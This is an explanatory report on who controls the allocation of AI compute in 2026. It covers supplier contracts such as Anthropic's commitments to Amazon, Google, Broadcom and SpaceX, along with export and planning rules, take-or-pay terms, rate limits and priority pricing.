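# Who decides how AI compute is allocated: contracts, public regulation and community-set rules

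## What is being allocated, and what kinds of rules allocate it?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, but Google and Amazon design their own, called the TPU and Trainium. These chips are costly and scarce, and a data centre's operator can cut a customer off. Many AI developers therefore depend on others to decide how much compute they get, at what price and for what use. Most of these decisions rest on private contracts. Governments make others through export law, duties on large users and programmes that allocate publicly funded compute. A smaller number rest on rules that researchers and engineers have written for themselves.

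AI compute is unevenly distributed across companies and countries. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. It also estimates that the United States hosted around 75 per cent of high-performance AI compute in 2025, and the European Union less than 5 per cent.

### Training, inference and the units of capacity

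Training produces a model. The chips process a vast body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A large training run needs thousands of chips working as one machine over very fast links, while inference consists of separate requests that smaller groups of chips can handle. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that an inference cluster constantly exchanges traffic with the internet, whereas a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site, so a data-centre operator can often guess which is running without looking at the customer's files.

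The same chips can usually do either training or inference, but time spent on one is unavailable for the other. In December 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, publicly asked to rent Nvidia GB300 chips. According to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, Musk wanted them for Grok's inference so that SpaceX could keep the part of its Colossus 2 supercomputer that it had not rented out for training.

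Developers want so much compute because using more of it has reliably produced better models. Researchers have found scaling laws in many areas of AI, which means that performance on the training task improves predictably as training compute increases. Heim and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years.

People who rent chips count in chip-hours, meaning one accelerator for one hour. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes a startup, backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, that needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run in 2025 and could not find a suitable contract. The run would need about 173,000 chip-hours. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the price of an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an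 hour in March 2026. At that rate, the run would cost about $406,000.

Regulators who want to know how big a training run is count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total for a run is a product of four things:

total FLOP = number of chips × seconds of running × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

If the startup's 120 chips were H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and ran at 40 per cent of that peak, the two-month run would take about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a developer. It is often far higher than the startup's total. Heim and colleagues give 10²⁶ FLOP as an example, which is about 400 times as much. But training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do in a narrow field. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of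 proteins better than any human, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train.

Builders and utilities measure a site in megawatts, the electrical power it can draw. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300 chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, at an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips and more than 200 megawatts in December 2025. Both figures imply roughly two kilowatts per chip, which must also cover the servers, networking and cooling. Megawatts are useful for comparing sites that hold the same kind of chip but misleading otherwise, because a newer accelerator does far more arithmetic with the same electricity. Chip-hours have the same defect, because an hour on an H100 and an hour on a GB300 are different goods at different prices.

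### Why anyone can ration compute

AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but compute is easier to control than any of these. Sastry and colleagues made the standard case for this in a 2024 report by nineteen researchers from universities, civil society and industry, several of them at OpenAI. In their summary of that report, Heim and colleagues list four properties of compute. It is detectable, because frontier training takes tens of thousands of advanced chips and a conspicuous amount of electricity. It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object that its owner can withhold, while anyone with a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can pass it on. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and measure their speed and the bandwidth between them. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, because a few companies, at some steps only one, design the chips, build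 the machines for making them and run the factories.

These properties belong to compute in bulk, and small clusters are easy to overlook. Hindustan Times reports that the chief technology officer of SF Compute, a firm that vets data centres and rents out their capacity, followed up a promising site in rural America and found AI servers running in what looked like a converted chicken coop. Heim and colleagues also concede that better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the compute needed for any given ability, so a rule aimed at large users will in time miss people who can do the same thing with less. They answer that the most capable models will still come from the few who can afford the most compute, but this holds only as long as adding compute keeps making models more capable.

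Remote access also complicates excludability because a customer can use a chip from another continent. Controlling where chips go is therefore not enough to control who uses them. A US export rule of November 2026 addresses this remote access.

Sastry and colleagues were thinking mainly of governments, but these properties make it just as easy for a private owner who rents out compute to exclude others. Garrido-Merchán (2026) concludes in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that exclusion becomes the default when a resource is this easy to meter and deny. On this account, compute is among the hardest AI inputs to share, although it is the easiest to govern.

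### Contract, state and community

Garrido-Merchán divides the governance of AI into market, state and commons. In the market frame, data, models and compute are private goods, and their owners allocate them through property and contract. In the state frame, a public regulator imposes binding rules. In the commons frame, a defined community pools resources and manages them under rules it sets itself, an idea Garrido-Merchán takes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on fisheries, forests and irrigation. Whether a resource is a commons depends on who holds the right to decide, not on whether the resource is physically scarce, though scarcity affects how hard a commons is to sustain.

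For compute, the frames correspond to three sources of rules. The sources differ in who decides, what happens to someone who breaks a rule, and who can change it.

| Source of the rule | Who decides | Typical sanction | Who may amend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The owner of the chips, in agreement with the customer | Suspension of service, loss of a deposit, a claim for damages | Both parties, or the supplier alone where its standard terms reserve that right |
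| State | A legislature, or an agency acting under a statute | Refusal of a licence, a fine, prosecution; in a public programme, loss of the award | The legislature or agency, by its own procedure and subject to the courts |
| Community | The people who use or supply the resource | A warning at first, exclusion for serious or repeated breaches | The members, most of whom can take part in the change |

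Standard terms are conditions that a supplier writes once for all its customers. They are legally contracts, but a small customer has about as much influence over them as over a statute, and gets less notice when they change. Sanctions differ in kind and speed. A cloud company can suspend an account the same day, and the customer has to dispute it afterwards, while a regulator generally has to establish a breach before it can impose a fine. A community can exclude a member only from something it controls, and few communities control accelerators.

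Real arrangements mix these sources. The BigScience workshop, an open collaboration of researchers, built a large language model on supercomputer time granted by public bodies. The state decided that the project would get the time, and the participants decided how to use it. Garrido-Merchán counts public compute programmes, such as the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC, as part of the commons family, but finds them weak on collective choice, the feature that separates a commons from a firm or a regulator. By that test, they look more like state allocation for a public-spirited purpose. Y Combinator's response to its startup's trouble is another hybrid. In July 2026 it launched a cluster reserved for the companies it backs. This pools capacity for a defined group, but unless those companies also write the rules, the cluster is a private service for members rather than a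 commons.

### One block of chips, from factory to user

SpaceX has been renting about 50,000 Nvidia H200 chips to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Contracts and public law alternately govern where such a block of chips goes, and no community is involved at any stage.

Nvidia sells its chips under purchase contracts, which largely determine who gets them within the United States. For customers abroad, export law limits whom Nvidia may supply, regardless of any agreement between the companies.

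The chips then need a building with power. Local authorities grant or refuse permits, and the grid operator decides when a site may connect. Data centre operators can sometimes shorten the wait by generating their own electricity, but that also needs approval. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 42 months in Germany. They calculate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre around $550 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. Local planning offices can therefore have a large influence on where compute is built, even if they never consider AI policy.

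Once the chips are running, a lease determines which developer may use them. SpaceX rents to Anthropic, Google and others on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to Parekh's newsletter essay *AI* (2026). In November 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on the H200s and that SpaceX was offering them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 per chip-hour, below the going rate of $6.53. When Sen relayed the report in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, the companies had not responded to questions about it. At $5 an hour the whole block would bring in about $180 million a month, and the short notice period leaves SpaceX with the risk of losing that income if a tenant leaves. Anthropic's other supply contracts have quite different terms.

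During the lease, Anthropic's managers divide the computing hours between training new models and serving customers. They answer to the company's owners, and customers have no vote in the decision.

End users also have a contract, under which they pay a subscription or a price per token (the fragment of text in which providers measure a model's input and output) rather than buying chip-hours. In May 2026, Anthropic gave paying subscribers a separate monthly allowance for agent tools, which carry out long tasks on their own and use a lot of compute. From 15 June, it charged that use at the full rates that programmers pay (finanzen.at, *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf*, 2026). Employers may add their own limits. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget by April, then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. An engineer at Uber may reach that cap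 well before any limit in the contracts that Nvidia, SpaceX or Anthropic have agreed to.

### Supply in late 2026

Compute was scarce and increasingly expensive for most of 2026. SemiAnalysis found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By October 2026 cloud companies were demanding multi-year commitments, often with as much as 30 per cent paid upfront. Short-term rents were more volatile. H100 and B200 rents dipped about 23 per cent below their January level in the first quarter, according to the Russian report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), and B200 rents dropped 31 per cent in three weeks of June. Yet by October, as Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* shows, renting an H200 or a B200 cost more than twice as much as in January. In November contract rents for the B300 and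 GB300 fell 10 per cent, the first monthly fall that SemiAnalysis had seen for many contracts. The Chinese financial wire 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), citing The Information, reports larger drops of 30 to 40 per cent within weeks on some multi-year contracts, partly because the new export rule left more chips on the American market. Musk countered that only blocks below about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper and that large, well-networked ones were still rising in price. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports that some AI companies had begun to resell capacity they had over-ordered. It also cites TechCrunch's finding that the main rental indexes had stayed fairly stable, which would suggest that chips were poorly distributed among companies more than that there was a general surplus. The B200's hourly rent fell by 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November, after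 more than doubling since January.

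## How do contracts between AI developers and their suppliers divide capacity?

The largest AI developers reserve most of their compute a year or more before they use it, often in unfinished buildings. The contract sets how much capacity the developer gets and when, what it owes if it uses less than it promised, and who may end the contract early. Companies seldom publish these terms. The main exception is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October. Anthropic amended the filing in November and increased some of the sums.

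### Reserving capacity and taking delivery

Anthropic has promised Amazon, Google and Microsoft to spend set amounts on their cloud services. It has also reserved space at a particular site with Nscale, a London startup that rents out AI chips. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Ramps Up Infrastructure Spending Ahead Of IPO, Says Report*, Anthropic will take about 460 megawatts in the first of three buildings on a campus in West Virginia, which Nscale will fill with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Anthropic leases particular machines from Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs. A spending commitment usually lets the developer move to newer chips as the cloud company installs them, but the number of chips it gets depends on the price. A lease on particular machines fixes the number, but the developer may still be paying for them when better ones come out.

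In 2026 Anthropic also began to commit to buildings and chips separately. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, partners provide a data centre's land, power and day-to-day operation, and Anthropic leases the chips inside it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company wants "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". It can then choose the chips when it knows more about its needs.

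Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so its contracts need delivery milestones, dates by which the supplier must have a given amount of capacity running. According to a table in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic can drop any tranche that Microsoft fails to deliver. It can also leave its contracts with Nscale and with Lambda, another company that rents out Nvidia chips, over certain missed targets. Delays matter because Anthropic has more demand than it has compute to serve. Parekh, drawing on reporting by The Information, estimates that each month saved in Anthropic's data-centre programme is worth $1.3 billion.

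After the supplier installs the chips, the customer checks that they run as promised, and full billing starts only once the customer accepts them. Nscale can charge Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. If a building is late, Nscale loses income and Anthropic goes without the chips it had planned on. SpaceX charges different fees while it is bringing capacity online.

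Some suppliers have yet to find the money or premises they need. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to raise financing, and $34.9 billion of the roughly $41.3 billion Lambda deal depends on Lambda securing a lease on a facility. The chip designer AMD has attached conditions on pricing and financing to its contract. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) highlights a figure that Anthropic added in early November. Of its roughly $895.4 billion in commitments of every kind, about $213.8 billion either can already be terminated by a party or depends on conditions such as financing, facilities or regulatory approval. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027. Most of the uncertain supply would therefore come after that date, and a lender or planning authority may decide whether Anthropic receives it.

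### Paying for capacity that goes unused

Under a take-or-pay term, the buyer pays for a minimum amount even if it uses less. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, by April 2036 or pay Amazon the difference, under what the Indian newspaper Mint calls a true-up provision. Its Google contract has the same rule. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes a September draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

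The arithmetic is simple. When the buyer uses less than the minimum:

shortfall payment = minimum spend − value of the compute used

cost per unit used = contract price × (minimum spend ÷ value of the compute used)

If Anthropic used only $80 billion of Amazon's services, it would owe another $30 billion. It would then have paid $110 billion for $80 billion worth of compute, or 37.5 per cent more than the contract price for each unit used (110 ÷ 80 = 1.375).

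A minimum also influences where a developer sends its work, because work within the minimum adds nothing to what the developer owes. Suppose Anthropic was on course to spend exactly its $110 billion minimum with Amazon when another cloud company offered the same compute for 20 per cent less. Moving $10 billion of work there would cost Anthropic an extra $8 billion, because it would still owe Amazon the full $110 billion. Anthropic has built software that spreads its work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, which UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* presents as a way to depend less on any one supplier. The software makes switching technically possible, but the minimums remove much of the financial reason to switch.

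Anthropic says in its prospectus that demand has consistently exceeded its compute and that it has underestimated its needs in the past. When it runs short, it buys compute on short commitments. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of compute this way, at prices it described as significantly higher than under its multi-year contracts. Compute costs rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third, and Anthropic attributed much of the fall in its margin to the short-term purchases. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called future demand a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that mistakes are hard to avoid. A developer that reserves too much compute owes shortfall payments, while one that reserves too little pays high short-term prices or turns customers away.

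Longer contracts carry more risk. The Broadcom leases last five years, and the big cloud contracts last between six and a half and ten. Some agreements for power and dedicated data centres last 20 years. Their payments rise annually and include take-or-pay charges for compute, and Anthropic bears uncapped fuel costs. Global Data Center Hub points out that a power contract on these terms will outlast several generations of chips. If the data centre built around it loses its purpose after ten years, Anthropic still owes another ten years of payments.

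### Minimums, caps and estimates

Some of the sums in Anthropic's contracts are amounts it must pay, some are the most it could pay, and others are forecasts. The table uses Tom's Hardware's compilation of the terms in the October prospectus, except for the Google figure, which is the higher one that Muppidi and Huang took from the November version.

| Supplier | Amount | What the amount is | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
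|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion, excluding interest | Fixed rent | Five-year leases; some capacity from 2026, more from 2027 | Only on a default |
| Google | $121.3 billion | Minimum | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google commits an uncured material breach |
| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion | Estimate | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated; payment depends on the capacity made available |
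| Amazon | $110 billion | Minimum | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon commits an uncured material breach |
| SpaceX | $120.5 billion | Cap | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once fixed periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Minimum | November 2026 to May 2033 | If Microsoft commits an uncured material breach, or for tranches it does not deliver |
| Nscale | $44.6 billion | Cap | Into 2033 | For missed delivery or availability targets, or an uncured material breach |
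| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Approximate total, mostly conditional | Into 2034 | For $34.9 billion, if Lambda does not secure its facility in time; otherwise for missed milestones or an uncured material breach |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Estimate | First capacity in 2027 | If AMD commits an uncured material breach |

The minimums and fixed rents add up to about $437 billion. The SpaceX and Nscale caps add another $165 billion, and the two estimates add between $145 billion and $170 billion. Tom's Hardware combined these with the Lambda deal and got roughly $800 billion. That total is a fair measure of Anthropic's plans, but Anthropic has promised to pay little more than half of it regardless of how much compute it uses.

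Reuters counted at least $518 billion in Anthropic's obligations to six partners in the September draft, about 80 per cent of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. The latest figure, in the amendment of 10 November, is $900.9 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that substantially all of it is for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and much of the rest extending to 2045. The totals differ because the deals kept growing and each count includes different kinds of obligation, such as leases that have not started.

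Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, so it can afford these contracts only if it keeps growing quickly.

### Leaving a contract

Anthropic can leave most of its large contracts only after an uncured material breach by the supplier. A breach is material if it defeats an important purpose of the contract, and uncured if the supplier has been notified and has not fixed it within the time allowed. Months without the promised chips might qualify, but a few hours of disruption normally would not. Anthropic cannot leave these contracts because demand falls, another supplier offers a cheaper deal or its research strategy changes, since none of these is the supplier's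 failure.

For smaller failures, supply contracts usually give the customer credits against later bills and sometimes damages, but money is of limited use in a shortage. A developer that ends a contract over late delivery still has to find the chips elsewhere, and Anthropic's third quarter shows how much more it may pay for them at short notice.

Suppliers and their lenders also need remedies in case the tenant stops paying. In October 2026, several banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom must cover the gap between 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom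 would pay $9 billion, since 72.5 per cent of $40 billion is $29 billion, and the lenders would lose the other $11 billion. Broadcom's liability could reach about $43 billion.

SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic are far easier to end, because either side can leave on 90 days' notice. They cover Nvidia chips at SpaceX's Colossus and Colossus II data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. The companies have amended the terms several times since May 2026 but have always kept this right to leave. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) confirms that the November amendment left the exit terms unchanged. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the rent will be about $3.1 billion a month.

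Once either company can give notice, Anthropic is committed to paying SpaceX only for the three-month notice period. At $3.1 billion a month, that is about $9.3 billion, less than 8 per cent of the $120.5 billion reported in headlines. Before then, the fixed periods in the agreements make the commitment larger. If each company gave notice as soon as it could, the agreements would end between early April and late June 2027. The most Anthropic is bound to pay from December onwards is therefore roughly $22 billion, the cost of seven months at the full rate. Any further payments depend on both companies choosing to continue.

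Musk said in May that SpaceX had asked for the short notice period and might need the compute back if supply became very tight, according to Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. The short notice period also had a legal advantage. The SEC generally requires a company to publish a contract on which its business substantially depends. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that SpaceX used the exit right to argue that its business did not substantially depend on Anthropic. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily move the capacity to other customers because frontier compute was scarce.

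These contracts probably differ in large part because some suppliers can find another tenant more easily than others. Almost every AI developer can use Nvidia chips. Google's TPUs suit fewer customers, and an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that this makes them riskier to lease again. Apart from Microsoft's, the contracts that Anthropic can leave most easily are all for Nvidia chips, while the Broadcom leases on TPUs allow no exit except through default. But Amazon and Microsoft have also secured large minimums even though both can resell capacity to many other customers, so bargaining power and the cost of building ahead of demand must matter too.

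### Anthropic's H200 chips

Anthropic reportedly declined to renew its lease on SpaceX's block of H200 chips late in 2026. SpaceX is asking a new tenant for a monthly rent equal to about 6 per cent of what Anthropic will soon be paying SpaceX each month. The decision is consistent with a customer giving up its oldest chips first.

SpaceX cut its prices the same week. Sen, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that rents for small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips fell from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12, close to the bulk rates Anthropic and Google had been paying. SpaceX plans to install another generation of chips in 2027, which gives it a reason to rent out its older machines quickly. That plan and the wider fall in rents in November may have contributed as much to the cuts as Anthropic's departure did.

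An unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, which circulated online in November, went further than SemiAnalysis and claimed the whole SpaceX deal would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, but that he expected the opposite. Later that month he said Anthropic would probably keep renting and might want another 10 gigawatts. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic may want more of SpaceX's newest chips and fewer of its old ones.

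The same clause can favour either side, depending on the market. If rents fall, Anthropic can leave for a cheaper supplier or threaten to. If rents rise, SpaceX can give notice and rent the chips to someone who pays more, or use them again for its own Grok models. Amazon's minimum protects it from the risk of Anthropic leaving when rents fall. In return, Amazon must keep capacity available to Anthropic for ten years, even if another customer would pay more.

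### Can SpaceX reclaim compute if Claude harms humanity?

In May 2026 Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that took the right steps to make their AI good for humanity. In a part of the post quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, Musk also said SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if a tenant's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison took this to mean that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called it a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

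Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, found that the official announcement did not mention such a right and that it was unclear whether the contract did. No published contract wording settles the matter. The effect of any such clause would depend on details that a social media post leaves out, such as who judges the harm, whether Anthropic gets time to respond and how quickly it would lose access to the chips.

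SpaceX's right to reclaim capacity over harm to humanity may add less in practice than it appears to, because after March 2027 SpaceX can end either agreement for any reason with 90 days' notice. The right would matter mainly during the fixed periods, or if SpaceX could use it at once, since a sudden loss of capacity would be much worse for Anthropic than one with three months' warning. Musk has said that SpaceX would not leave Anthropic "hanging" and would offer a reasonable way out. Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management thought the provision mattered less than the person in charge. He put the odds that the deal would still exist in two years at 80 per cent, and attributed the remaining doubt to Musk's habit of changing his mind.

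### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has made commitments on a similar scale, but the public knows less about their terms. It has also filed confidentially for a share sale, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said will not happen in 2026. It therefore has no public prospectus to use in comparing its minimums and exit rights with Anthropic's.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI raised its commitment to AWS by $100 billion in early 2026. OpenAI expected to spend about $45 billion on servers that year, mostly with Microsoft, up from $17 billion in 2024. It expects to share the costs of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan, with Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX. An Anthropic lease with Broadcom and a joint project like Stargate both draw on outside money, but Anthropic owes rent under a lease, while partners in a joint project may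 also share its losses. The terms that determine how much of any loss OpenAI's partners would bear are not public.

The two developers accounted for about half of the roughly $2 trillion in contracted future business that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle reported that spring. They have therefore already claimed a large share of the capacity these companies will build. Smaller developers must compete for the rest, often at short notice and higher prices.

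### Why suppliers want long commitments

Most builders of large data centres cannot pay for them from their own funds. Nscale's West Virginia campus, with its power plant, will cost an estimated $71 billion, of which $47 billion is for chips. A bank that lends for such a project wants to know who will use it, and a signed lease from a large tenant is the best available evidence. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start. Global Data Center Hub argues that these commitments allow landlords, chip lessors and power companies to raise the money. A gas-fired power station needs a customer for decades, so its developer asks for take-or-pay terms and for someone else to bear the fuel cost.

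Microsoft signed a letter of intent for Nscale's West Virginia site in March 2026, which usually leaves both sides free to withdraw, and a few months later decided not to proceed. Anthropic then signed a six-year contract, so Nscale now has a tenant whose payments it can show to lenders and to investors in its planned share sale. A contract that Anthropic could leave on 90 days' notice would have given them little assurance. SpaceX could offer those terms because it had already built Colossus for its own models and did not need a tenant's commitment to finance it.

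The value of a promise to pay depends on the credit of the company making it. According to the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. That may be why Broadcom has had to guarantee so much of the debt raised against Anthropic's leases. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in an earlier arrangement, a company that bought Google's chips and leased them to Anthropic carried about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, has warned that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

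The newer suppliers are also vulnerable if lenders become less willing to fund them. Anthropic warns investors that some providers depend on outside financing, and that its capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive if that financing becomes unavailable. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies whose only substantial revenue came from AI data centres, and predicted that many small cloud companies would fail. He competes with those companies for tenants, so he has an interest in saying this. Long contracts make it possible to finance data centres as long as lenders remain confident in the tenant, but they do not guarantee construction.

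### Suppliers who are also investors and rivals

Several of Anthropic's suppliers own part of it, sell its models and compete with it. Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and may invest another $20 billion. It has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in three instalments, each depending on Anthropic reaching certain levels of computing capacity. AMD has promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as well as supplying it with chips. When Anthropic went public, it arranged to sell $26 billion of shares privately to business partners, including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

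In the first half of 2026, 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through its relationships with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop rival models too. Anthropic told investors that the incentives of companies with several roles "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that it would suffer if a supplier reduced, repriced or ended its access to compute.

A supplier in this position can apply pressure without breaking a contract. It could give its own researchers the first chips of a new generation, raise prices when the contract is renewed or promote its own model to the customers they share. Financing can also give a supplier leverage. Anthropic can pay part of its rent to Broadcom by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest. If Anthropic's revenue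 falls short of agreed conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom may convert the notes at 85 per cent of the market price. Every $1 billion of notes would then convert into shares worth about $1.18 billion, so Anthropic would give up a larger stake when its business was doing badly.

This leverage has limits. Amazon's shares carry no votes, its stake cannot exceed 12 per cent, and it has neither a seat nor an observer on Anthropic's board. As an investor, it would also lose money if it damaged the company. The contracts that commit Anthropic to minimum purchases also commit its suppliers to provide the capacity. If Amazon withheld promised compute, it would risk a material breach that could cost it up to $110 billion in revenue. Competition law and rules on switching between clouds may also restrain suppliers.

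SpaceX is the harder case because it competes with Anthropic through Grok and is the only supplier that Cape Fear Advisors found able to leave on 90 days' notice. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Roytburg that whoever controls the data centre currently controls how AI gets applied. He also expected Anthropic to make plans for three, six and twelve months ahead in case it loses the site. Those plans will be hard to carry out in early 2027 because much of the capacity that could replace SpaceX's will not be available by then.

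SpaceX would also lose a great deal. An unnamed customer provided 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic. SpaceX told the SEC in June that it could easily find other tenants, but by November it was cutting its rents.

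## Who gets capacity inside a company or a cloud when it runs short?

A developer's customers and researchers can want more compute than it has, even if it reserved capacity years ahead. Some of them must then wait, pay extra or go without. The supplier's standard terms largely determine which customers these are, while managers decide which researchers inside the company are affected. Shortages may well continue, because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to a May 2026 estimate in *AI scaling*, a summary of trends by the research institute Epoch AI.

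### Limits, quotas and paid priority

Most suppliers of AI models start with a rate limit, the maximum number of requests or tokens a customer may use per minute. A common method gives each customer an allowance that requests use up and that refills steadily. With a limit of 60,000 tokens a minute, the allowance refills by 1,000 tokens a second up to a ceiling. When it is empty, the service rejects further requests until it has refilled enough. This protects the supplier from sudden bursts, but a customer can still run an agent all day just below the limit. Usage caps address this by limiting total use over several hours, a day or a week.

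Agents led many suppliers to tighten their caps in the spring of 2026. Counting messages had worked tolerably well when most were short questions, but one message to an agent can set off hours of work. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* lists several changes. GitHub announced new limits for its coding assistant, Copilot, on 10 April, and users who reach them have to wait or switch to another model. Windsurf, a rival tool, introduced daily and weekly quotas and sells extra use at the rates programmers pay. OpenAI switched from charging businesses a flat price per message for its coding agent, Codex, to charging by the token. It also adjusted its cheaper Plus plan to suit many short sessions across the week rather than a few intensive ones. According to AI Central's newsletter article *Sold Out* (2026), Google used to count Gemini subscribers' prompts but now weights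 them by the complexity of the request and the length of the conversation.

Anthropic also rations by time of day. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reports that in late March 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of tokens users could consume between 5 a.m. and 11 a.m. Pacific Time on weekdays. Those hours cover the morning in New York and much of the afternoon in London, when American and European customers are both at work. For a time Anthropic also doubled the allowance outside peak hours. Chips cost about as much to own at night as during the day, so moving work to quiet hours lets a supplier serve more of it with the same machines. Customers whose staff work fixed hours gain little from this. One user complained of reaching the limit in about 45 minutes after weeks of never reaching it.

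Customers who can plan ahead may pay for priority. In 2025 Anthropic sold a Priority Tier, under which a customer committed to a number of tokens per minute for one to twelve months. Requests above that number fell back to the ordinary service. OpenAI's Scale Tier worked similarly, with a minimum purchase of 30 days. Both sold reserved throughput, which is capacity that the supplier sets aside. An ordinary rate limit only caps what a customer may use if capacity is available. Both companies also offered half-price batch processing for work that could wait up to 24 hours.

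Companies that rent out chips ration them mainly by price and contract length. Late in 2025 CoreWeave, one of the largest AI cloud companies, raised its prices by more than 20 per cent and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one. Hindustan Times reports that some clouds want startups to find a guarantor. *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (Observer, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in November 2026 that customers renewing multi-year rentals of its older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. A young company with little credit can therefore lose its place to an established one, even if it would use the chips better.

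### What an uptime promise is worth

Uptime is the share of a period during which a service works. Small differences in the percentage correspond to large differences in lost time:

hours lost = (1 − uptime) × hours in the period

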